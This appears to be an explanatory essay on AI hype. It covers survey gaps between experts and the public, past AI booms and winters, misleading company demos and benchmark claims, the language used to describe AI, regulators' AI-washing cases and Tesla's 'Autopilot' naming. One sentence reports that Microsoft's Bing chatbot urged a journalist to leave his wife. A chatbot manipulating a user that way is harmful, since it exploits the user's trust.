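When news stories compare experts with the public, they most often quote views on whether AI will do good. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The figures are 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. The Next Web used these numbers to describe a gulf between the people building AI and the people living with it.

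These figures all come from the Pew Research Center, which asked 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year whether AI would have a positive impact over the next 20 years. Someone can answer no because they think AI is useless or because they think it is powerful and expect others to profit from it. The answers are also more than two years old, and the systems have changed a lot since then.

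Some of the public's pessimism seems to depend on a high opinion of AI's abilities. In the same surveys, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. The public was also more likely than the experts to expect job losses among teachers and doctors. People who think AI can't teach or diagnose have less reason to worry about those losses, though some may fear that employers will replace staff with AI even if it does the job badly.

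### Do experts have a reason to be optimistic?

One objection to using experts as the yardstick is that many of them gain if people believe in AI. Pew defined experts as people who had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and said their work related to AI. Most of them have careers that depend on the field, and people who expected little good from AI would have been less likely to join it. Funding may also affect which findings reach the public. The Next Web notes that Google and OpenAI help fund the AI Index.

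The objection is strong for Pew's questions about benefit, where no outcome can yet show who was right, but weaker for LEAP's forecasts. If self-interest drove those forecasts, people in the industry should have predicted faster progress than economists and policy researchers did. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between expert groups and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could miss a bias among those with the most to gain.

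Superforecasters have no obvious stake in AI, and their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. Where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually predicted less progress, which is consistent with mild optimism among experts. But superforecasters expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than experts did, and the experts' forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems have since proved too low.

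## How did earlier waves of AI promises rise and fall?

Researchers, governments and companies have promised intelligent machines since the 1950s. More than once, the promises attracted money and press attention, the machines fell short and funders withdrew, leaving a slump known in the field as an AI winter. This history only partly supports the sceptics who often cite it as a reason to discount what companies say about AI now, because some ridiculed promises later came true.

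### The perceptron

In the summer of 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a design for a machine that would learn to recognise patterns. He worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and the US Navy paid for the project. Light sensors feed a large set of units through random connections, and the units' combined signals determine an answer such as "square" or "circle". During training an experimenter forces the machine to give the correct answer. The units then active gain strength, so the machine becomes more likely to give the same answer to a similar picture.

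In the laboratory's journal, Rosenblatt (1958) introduced a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". His evidence was more modest. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 units voting for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time about a shape it had already seen and 85% of the time about a new one, compared with 50% for guessing. He thought perceptrons could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands, and that later machines might translate speech, summarise scientific papers and land aircraft, but he wrote that nobody should expect practical applications soon.

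Newspapers described the perceptron as a brain. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" on 13 July 1958, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, and a Tulsa paper announced a Frankenstein monster. Rosenblatt contributed to this image himself. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes his claim that people could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence.

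Leading researchers, as well as journalists, promoted the idea of a thinking machine. *Imagining the thinking machine* (Natale and Ballatore, 2020) found this in about 200 articles published between 1950 and 1975 in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, where researchers often wrote for a wider readership. The researchers also treated current failures as problems that someone would soon solve. These findings complicate the common account in which journalists exaggerate and scientists try to correct them. Rosenblatt fit that account when he compared reporters covering the perceptron to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) and said he had meant it as a model of the brain, not an invention.

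The Mark I, which Rosenblatt's team went on to build, had 400 light sensors and took up a room. Film from the mid-1960s shows a researcher teaching the machine to tell men from women in photographs, and the machine labels the long-haired Beatle George Harrison a woman. The simplest perceptrons also had a mathematical limit. They could not answer "yes" when exactly one of two lamps was on and "no" otherwise, because if either lamp alone was enough to produce a "yes", both together pushed even harder towards "yes".

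In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their book *Perceptrons*. They favoured symbolic AI, in which people write out the knowledge and rules that the machine uses. In the usual history, as TripleAmpersand (2020) describes it, the book caused an AI winter that lasted a decade and a half. Olazaran, writing in *Social Studies of Science*, argues that this account took hold because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own funding and authority.

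Rosenblatt died in 1971, when most of his peers regarded the perceptron as a failure. As Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) point out in *perceptron*, the networks behind today's chatbots are its direct descendants. These networks are much larger and have many layers, which removes the limit that the two lamps illustrate.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made no grand promises for ELIZA, his 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for patterns in what people typed and turned their statements into replies. When a woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA replied "your boyfriend made you come here."

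Users overestimated Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA. He wrote in 1966 that some were very hard to convince that it was not human, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Therapists suggested using such programs to automate therapy, according to lecture notes on the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* page. By 1976 Weizenbaum was writing that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he spent much of his later career warning about computers.

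The best-known evidence that people overrated ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, is a story about his secretary. She had watched him work on the program for months, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. The story shows that people will confide in a machine, but it is weak evidence that she overrated it. She knew it was a program and may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed.

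The famous published conversation also calls for some caution. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares several versions and concludes that someone tidied the text before publication. In a 1965 copy from the MIT archives, the user hopes to get along with her father, while in the published text it is her mother. ELIZA had no crash because no industry had invested in it. Natale (2019) argues in *If software is narrative* that rival stories about the program lasted, and that they went well beyond what it did.

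### Expert systems and the winter that followed

Symbolic AI boomed in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as "if this, then that" rules. Their promoters said companies could capture scarce expertise in software and run it anywhere. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project, the Fifth Generation, to build computers that could reason and converse. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans in a 1983 book that Japan might take the lead in computing.

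Some of the systems worked well. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to choose components for customers' orders, and by the mid-1980s it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. But programmers had to get every rule from an expert and keep the rules up to date. The programs also handled unusual cases badly, because they could only apply the rules they had been given.

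The market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed in 1987, partly because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. A New York Times article the next year described an industry cutting back after failing to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like a person. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, cites the historian Thomas Haigh, who blames the AI winter of the late 1980s on a hype bubble that burst. XCON's success suggests that the products were less overhyped than the general reasoning their makers said would follow.

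Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, traced the slump and the recovery in the New York Times. They collected more than three million articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its view of AI's future on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

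The share of articles that discussed AI fell from 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, so the AI winter shows up mainly as a drop in coverage rather than as hostile coverage. Concern that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as large in the 2010s as in the 1980s.

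Those smaller trends are rough estimates. The workers agreed 70% of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic, and Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern even if only one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about one label in five was wrong. The fear of losing control appeared only 231 times in thirty years, though they found the same recent rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015.

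Their optimism score also mixes excitement about technical progress with hope that AI will do good, so it can't show how capable reporters thought AI was, let alone what readers thought.

### Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the US television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one against the evidence it found, and pressed the buzzer when its best score was high enough. The quiz suited this method because every clue has a correct answer that somebody has usually written down. Watson still made odd mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" when the category was US cities.

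IBM presented medicine as the next step. By 2013 the New York Times was reporting that Watson's technology would help doctors make diagnoses in a research project at the Cleveland Clinic. Fast and Horvitz use this passage to illustrate the growing hope for AI in healthcare. In 2015 IBM set up a division called Watson Health, and it spent about $4 billion buying companies that held medical data.

Choosing a cancer treatment turned out to be very different from answering a quiz clue. Patients' records are incomplete and full of abbreviations, and specialists often disagree about the best option. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before using it on patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. STAT also said much of the training had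 used invented cases instead of real patients. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health division's assets in 2022.

Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory was genuine, which made the medical claim more persuasive than it should have been. Viewers understandably judged Watson as they would a person, whose skills tend to go together, but IBM's engineers had less excuse because they knew how the system worked.

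### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users by February. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study in the *International Journal of Communication*, examines how the excitement built up. Bareis looked for recurring metaphors and stories in the websites of six chatbot makers, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles, all from November 2022 to August 2024.

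Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's opening page invited users to "Ask me anything!", though the program could not look anything up and often invented facts. Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good", and Bill Gates compared AI's importance with that of mobile phones and the internet. In February 2023 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife, which made chatbots seem sinister as well as clever.

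The newspaper also described a battle between technology giants. Bareis notes that it used this language more than the companies' own chief executives did, and that Google's Sundar Pichai said talk of a "race" sometimes worried him. Open letters about AI and human extinction brought the excitement to its peak in 2023. Bareis concludes that no company could have created the hype alone, because the hype also depended on journalists, politicians and an audience willing to pass it on.

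The contrast with BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, supports Bareis up to a point. Like ChatGPT, it gave wrong answers, but it flopped and Meta shut it down. Yet the comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from that of quality, since ChatGPT may have been much better to use. Bareis did not study what users came to believe.

He also defines hype as promising something exaggerated and implausible, which requires him to judge what is plausible. He treats trouble with logic as a natural result of how language models work, a judgement that has held up poorly because developers have since built models that prove theorems mathematicians could not. The slogan "Ask me anything!" was misleading in 2022 but is much less so now that chatbots can search the web.

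### The hype cycle

Gartner, a US consultancy, uses a single curve to describe how expectations of new technologies change over time. A breakthrough or launch triggers interest, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They then drop into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint. As users learn what the technology is good for, expectations rise again more gently, along a "slope of enlightenment", and settle on a "plateau of productivity". Brooks says that AI's bursts of hype have followed this general pattern, and reports that in November 2024 Gartner placed generative AI just past the peak.

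Critics object that the curve does not describe a measured pattern. Expectations have no agreed unit, the time axis has no fixed scale, and Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement, so almost any history can be made to fit afterwards. Bareis notes that critics of the curve have used the sociologist Arie Rip's work on "folk theories", which are patterns that people in a field take for granted without testing them.

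*The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Some spread without a period of disappointment. Of those that went through one, it estimated that six in ten never recovered.

The episodes above fit Gartner's hype cycle poorly. ELIZA had no trough, and Watson Health never recovered. Neural networks, the family of systems that began with the perceptron, fell out of favour around 1970, revived in the late 1980s, faded again and returned in the 2010s. The curve also tracks expectations rather than ability. Gartner put generative AI past its peak in 2024, but the systems improved greatly over the next two years.

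### How promises can make themselves true

The sociology of expectations, a branch of research on science and technology, studies the effects of promises as well as their accuracy. A promise about a technology attracts funders, who pay for research that would not otherwise happen, and researchers and students looking for good careers. Rivals join in for fear of being left behind, and the original claim becomes a target for a whole industry. If the work succeeds, the promise has helped bring about what it predicted.

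Rosenblatt toured US research centres around 1959 to persuade others to work on perceptrons. After his visit, a group at the Stanford Research Institute took up the idea, won US Army funding and built a larger learning machine than his. ChatGPT's launch had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, told the New York Times that the company had no choice but to compete once Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine.

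Investors also pay for expectations. *Beyond the AI hype* (2025), a briefing from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, put the value of AI start-ups at around 30 times their annual revenue, compared with about 12 times for software companies in general.

Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. Once funders had decided that neural networks were a dead end, few people were left to prove them wrong, and the lack of progress seemed to confirm the decision. If Olazaran is right about how that view became accepted, pessimism partly caused the failure of neural networks in the 1970s.

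Promises can't make every technology succeed, however. Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation project for ten years and IBM spent billions on Watson Health, but neither achieved what it had promised. People had to write more rules for every new subject an expert system covered, so extra money improved these systems only a little. Neural networks, which learn from examples, improved greatly with more data and computing power.

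Even neural networks depended on advances from outside AI research that owed little to the promises of the 1950s. Smithsonian magazine credits graphics chips, which engineers had developed for computer games, and the internet, which supplied huge amounts of text and images to learn from.

### False, early and true

Hyped claims about AI were wrong in different ways. Some were false descriptions of machines that already existed, such as the claim that the perceptron of 1958 responded like the human mind, which later developments did not make true.

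Other predictions were right but decades early. In the same article, Rosenblatt predicted speech translation and automatic summaries. Both long looked like fantasy, but chatbots now do them routinely. He was right that learning networks would make them possible, though the perceptron itself could not do them.

Some claims came true roughly on time despite criticism. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI had been expected to approach human reasoning only around 2050 but would now do so in 2026. Scientists and campaign groups accused her of hyping AI, and Bareis cites the speech as an example of hype's influence on politics. In November 2026 AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. In mathematics her forecast was, if anything, too cautious. Her forecast is harder to judge in other areas because "approach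 human reasoning" does not specify a task, and the best models still fell short of specialists' standards in Epoch AI's tests of ordinary office work.

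## What do AI companies tell the public, and when were they wrong?

Outsiders can check some of AI companies' claims much more easily than others. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a published test, while nobody can check a prediction about 2030 until then. Regulators and courts have examined only a few claims, so they have found far fewer misleading than critics have called hype.

### Five kinds of claim

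Test scores are the easiest company claims to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of "94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools". The AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, and "without tools" means the model could not run code or search the web.

Demonstrations make viewers feel they have seen an ability for themselves, but the company chooses the task and edits the video. A 2024 video for a text-to-video program included the claim that the program had made the scenes "without modification". That rules out later editing, but the company could still have picked the best of many attempts.

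Comparing a model to a person makes its test scores easier to understand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". A PhD shows that someone has done original research in one narrow subject, so no person is a PhD-level expert in everything, and it is unclear what test a model would have to pass to count as one. The comparison also encourages people to assume that a model with a PhD holder's knowledge has a PhD holder's other skills, which is unsafe because AI's abilities are uneven.

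In March 2025 Anthropic wrote to the White House that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. This was more precise than most forecasts of artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do nearly everything people can. The evidence for Anthropic's forecast was mixed in late 2026, when AI was settling famous conjectures but did not yet meet the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

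Product names can also imply an ability, especially a mental one. Microsoft calls its assistant Copilot, several companies sell "reasoning" models, and in May 2026 Anthropic gave its AI agents a feature called "dreaming" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'*, 2026). Companies also warn that AI may be dangerous, which some critics regard as another form of promotion.

### How a true score can mislead

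In March 2023 OpenAI said that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". According to Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), that ranking appeared to come from comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it before. Martínez estimated that the same score would beat about 62% of first-time candidates and about 48% of those who passed. Passing was still remarkable for a computer program in 2023, but "top 10%" made GPT-4 sound better than most practising lawyers.

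A company may also test a different model from the one people can use. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it mentioned only in the small print. LMArena later ranked the publicly released version 32nd.

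Sometimes a test's questions or answers are already in the model's training text, so the score partly measures memory. Companies can also run dozens of tests and advertise the ones on which their model leads.

Even a fair score may be a poor guide to how well a model does a whole job. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right, and an office task has 20 steps that must all be right. If the mistakes are independent and nobody catches them, the model completes the task correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). Current models often check and correct their own work, so the true figure could be much higher, but nobody can calculate it from the 95%.

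Test scores can also make AI look worse than it is. Some tests have errors in their answer keys. On others, leading models already score close to 100%, so a much better model may score only a point higher.

### What companies put in their videos

Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026), in *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, analysed 53 promotional videos that companies released on YouTube between August 2022 and July 2024. The videos covered 29 products of interest to designers, artists and other creative workers, including chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. They favoured launches, trailers and general introductions with many views, and excluded tutorials and paid posts by influencers. They divided the videos into 248 segments, labelled the words and images in each, and grouped the labels into six patterns of hype.

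| Pattern | Videos (out of 53) | What the videos do |
|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | 50 | Hide how the product works, inflate its performance, leave out risks or call it magic |
| Democratise AI | 23 | Promise that anyone can use it, or that it frees workers from dull tasks |
| Prophesy AI | 16 | Promise a revolutionary future, or build excitement about unfinished features |
| Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Present the product as an assistant, partner, muse or copilot |
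| AI washing | 11 | Borrow ChatGPT's reputation, compare unfairly with other products or offer AI as a cure for everything |
| Fearmongering | 8 | Suggest that people who don't use it will miss out or become obsolete |

One video promised to make users "10x more efficient". Another had a bold slogan above a note, in tiny, pale type, that the company had simulated the screens. Most videos mixed hype with useful information, and 17 of them explained technical details, such as how an image generator turns random noise into a picture.

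Zhu and colleagues put 50 of 53 videos under "Mystify AI", but they had no comparison group of adverts for other products. A video could fall under that label by leaving out risks, and only eight made any claim about safety or compliance with rules. Few adverts for any product list its dangers or explain how it works, so the count would probably be high for cars or headache pills too.

The researchers also judged the tone of the claims rather than whether they were true. They counted "10x more efficient" as hype because the company offered no evidence, and it would still count if some users really did work ten times faster. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how often two people coding separately chose the same label. They also used "AI washing" unusually broadly. The term normally means claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or that it uses AI more capably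 than it does. The researchers also applied it to companies that compare their chatbots with ChatGPT, though such comparisons may be true.

Fifteen videos presented AI as a person or companion, fewer than one might expect given the attention critics give to human-like language. But the researchers counted only promotional films, and a company can also suggest a person through a product's name or the way the product talks.

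### Names that imply a mind

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, including himself. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised naming that part "G0034" instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood anything.

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender took up the phrase in a 2026 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They studied the wording of scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts, and sorted human-like descriptions of AI into eight categories, as summarised by Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*. The categories cover:

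- thinking ("learning", "believing")
- the results of thinking ("skills")
- emotion ("struggling")
- communication ("answering")
- acting on one's own ("helping")
- human roles ("tutor")
- names and pronouns
- biological metaphors ("seeing")

Inie and her co-authors think this language leads people to trust AI with tasks it was not designed for. For example, a chatbot that writes well may seem fit to give health advice. They also fear the language hides who is responsible for bad output and harms some groups more than others. They suggest replacements, such as "the students used ChatGPT" for "ChatGPT assisted students", and "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence".

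The argument about responsibility is persuasive. A headline that blames "the AI" for a wrong medical answer leaves out the company that sold it and the clinic that installed it, and a reworded headline can name them. The argument about ability is weaker. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) say that human-like language over-sells a system that is "likely to under-deliver". That depends on the task, and in mathematics AI systems have lately exceeded most expectations. "Probabilistic automation" is not a neutral name either, since it could lead people to expect a machine that merely guesses.

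Neutral terms for AI capabilities are hard to find, and "reasoning" is an example. Companies use the word for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. Bender and Inie object that it implies a machine thinks. But a customer choosing between two models needs to know which one works through problems in steps, and a code name like "G0034" would not tell them.

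Many AI terms have a narrow technical meaning and a broader human one. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call the use of both at once "strategic polysemy" in a 2026 conference paper, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). Their examples include "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent". Anthropic's "dreaming" also fits. In its technical sense, it means that agents review recent work, find repeated mistakes and store useful notes for later. A developer who reads the documentation will learn this, but someone who sees only a headline may imagine a machine with an inner life. Researchers can test whether such terms change people's beliefs by running experiments on wording, but not by counting how often the terms appear.

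### Gemini and Siri

On 6 December 2023 Google published a video introducing Gemini, its new family of AI models. In it, a person draws a duck, moves cups around and makes hand gestures while chatting with Gemini, which seems to watch and reply immediately in a fluent voice. Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, reported the next day that no such conversation had taken place. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts, then added the voices.

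The typed prompts also gave the model more help than viewers saw. In the video, Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures. Google's explanation for developers revealed that someone had shown the model all three hand positions together, asked it what they were doing and hinted that it was a game. In a note under the video, Google disclosed only that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. Google defended the video as an illustration of what people could build with Gemini and said the prompts and outputs were real.

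The video misrepresented how people could use Gemini in 2023, but it was a fairly good forecast of later products. By 2025, Google's phone app let people talk to Gemini about what their camera was showing. The episode damaged Google's reputation for a while, but the company paid no fine.

Apple advertised features it had not finished. In June 2024 it previewed a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would draw on a user's messages, emails and calendar. An iPhone 16 advert that autumn showed the actor Bella Ramsey asking Siri for the name of a man from a café meeting a couple of months earlier. In the advert, Siri answered. In March 2025 Apple said the new Siri would take longer than expected, and it withdrew the advert.

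Later that month, customers filed a class action arguing that they had paid for a phone with abilities it lacked. In April the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that its AI features were "available now". In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would help run the new Siri.

Google's misleading Gemini video and Apple's unfinished Siri feature could affect people's beliefs differently. Someone who watched the video would overrate AI in general for a year or so. An iPhone owner who waited for the new Siri might conclude that AI doesn't work, even while other companies' assistants were improving quickly.

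### What the law counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in 1983. A company deceives people if it says or leaves out something that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, or that any particular customer was misled. It also expects a company to have good evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a company that guesses a figure breaks this rule even if the figure is right.

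Puffery is praise so vague or so obviously exaggerated that no sensible buyer would rely on it, and the law allows it. In a well-known US case, Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan on its own was puffery because nobody can measure "better". In AI advertising, "sites beyond imagination", from a video that Zhu and colleagues studied, is clearly puffery, while "98% accurate" is clearly a measurable claim. "PhD-level expert" falls in between because it sounds like a measurement, but a company could argue that everybody knows it is a figure of speech.

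Forecasts usually don't meet the legal test for deception, because a statement about the future is neither true nor false when someone makes it. A regulator or customer usually has to show that the speaker did not believe the forecast or had no reasonable basis for it. A 1995 law also protects publicly traded US companies from investors' lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't show that the speaker knew the statement was false. The law does not protect statements made in a company's initial public offering.

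The law therefore deals best with specific claims about existing products. Companies face little legal risk for vague claims and distant predictions, which may do more to shape how the public sees AI.

### AI washing

The FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, have acted against companies that overstated their use of AI. The table lists four early cases.

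| Company and product | Claim | Regulator's allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big" | It did not have the AI abilities it described | $225,000 penalty (SEC, March 2024) |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not back up the claim | $175,000 penalty (SEC, March 2024) |
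| DoNotPay, legal service | It was "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment and a warning to past subscribers (FTC, final order February 2025) |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | Its detector was 98% accurate | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text | No payment, but a ban on claims without evidence (FTC, final order August 2025) |

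Workado's case shows how a detector's score can depend on the test. According to the FTC, the company built its detector with academic writing but sold it for text of every kind. On a test split evenly between human and AI writing, tossing a coin gives 50% accuracy, so 53% accuracy is almost useless.

All four companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, and Delphia and Global Predictions neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The payments total $593,000, a very small sum for the AI industry.

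None of the four companies that settled was a leading AI developer. The largest companies may make fewer false statements about existing products, have better lawyers, or rely more on forecasts and puffery, but four settlements aren't enough to tell which. The settlements do suggest that a customer who distrusts all AI claims because of cases like these would be judging OpenAI or Google by firms that had much less to sell.

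### Tesla's "Autopilot"

Tesla has sold driver-assistance software under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The software can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over. From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found in December 2025 that Tesla's use of names including "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV adopted the findings of a judge who wrote that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending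 Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV softened this by giving the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot".

Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licences, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla also went to court to overturn the DMV's order, which its lawyers called "deeply flawed", according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026).

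Tesla argued in a filing that everyone who bought or used the software saw "clear and repeated statements" that it did not make the car autonomous. In the same filing, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), the company complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on a law professor.

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published a survey of 2,005 drivers. It gave them the names of five driver-assistance systems, without saying who made them or what they did, and asked which activities would be safe while using each one. For "Autopilot", 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name. About 6% thought a nap would be all right with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the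 others.

The name "Autopilot" made a system sound more capable than it was, but "Super Cruise" had the opposite effect. Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the other systems, did let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, yet most respondents thought this would be unsafe.

Tesla replied that the survey did not represent its owners, who have read the warnings and used the system. This was fair, because the IIHS had measured first impressions of a word. In 2022 the institute surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. It found that 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, so warnings and experience had not removed the belief. But so were 53% of Super Cruise users, although that name is much less suggestive, and 12% of Nissan ProPilot Assist users. How a system behaves on the road may therefore matter more than its name once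 people use it every day.

Private lawsuits against Tesla have been less successful than the DMV's case. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of an investor suit over the company's self-driving claims. The judges found that the investors had not identified any false statement they could sue over (Perera, 2025, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*).

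Car buyers did better at first. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed a limited group of Californian customers to sue Tesla together over its self-driving claims. *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) quotes the judge as observing that Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising and reaches people through its website, social media, sales events, newsletters and Elon Musk's personal Twitter account. The Ninth Circuit threw out the order in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The drivers then asked a larger panel of the court's judges to reconsider.

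That ruling matters beyond Tesla. Customers have a harder time suing as a group when a company spreads its message through thousands of posts, interviews and web pages than when it runs the same television advert every night, because each customer may have seen something different. This variation also makes it hard for researchers to measure the effect of industry messaging.

In October 2026 Tesla began calling the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while it sought approval there, but kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Dutch regulators, who had approved a more restricted version in April, said that a car using it "is not self-driving". Europeans and Americans may now form different beliefs about similar software because a regulator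 objected to the name in Europe but not in the United States.

### The companies' side

Companies can fairly reply that many of their boldest claims came true. For example, the head of Google DeepMind predicted much more accurately than most experts when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

Some claims were false when a company made them but close to true soon afterwards. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had only found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Thirteen months later OpenAI released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a far more important result. People who had concluded from the Erdős episode that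 AI could only look up old mathematics would have been badly wrong by then.

Investors and customers also need forecasts. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so anyone who lends money for one must estimate what AI will be able to do when it opens. A hospital that signs a five-year software contract must make a similar estimate. Developers have seen unreleased models and know how quickly the latest ones improved, so outsiders would have less information if developers never made predictions.

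Developers gain when people believe their predictions, and some of those predictions have been far too optimistic. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Tesla also sold cars with the claim that they had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, but in January 2025 Musk conceded that many of them would need a new computer.

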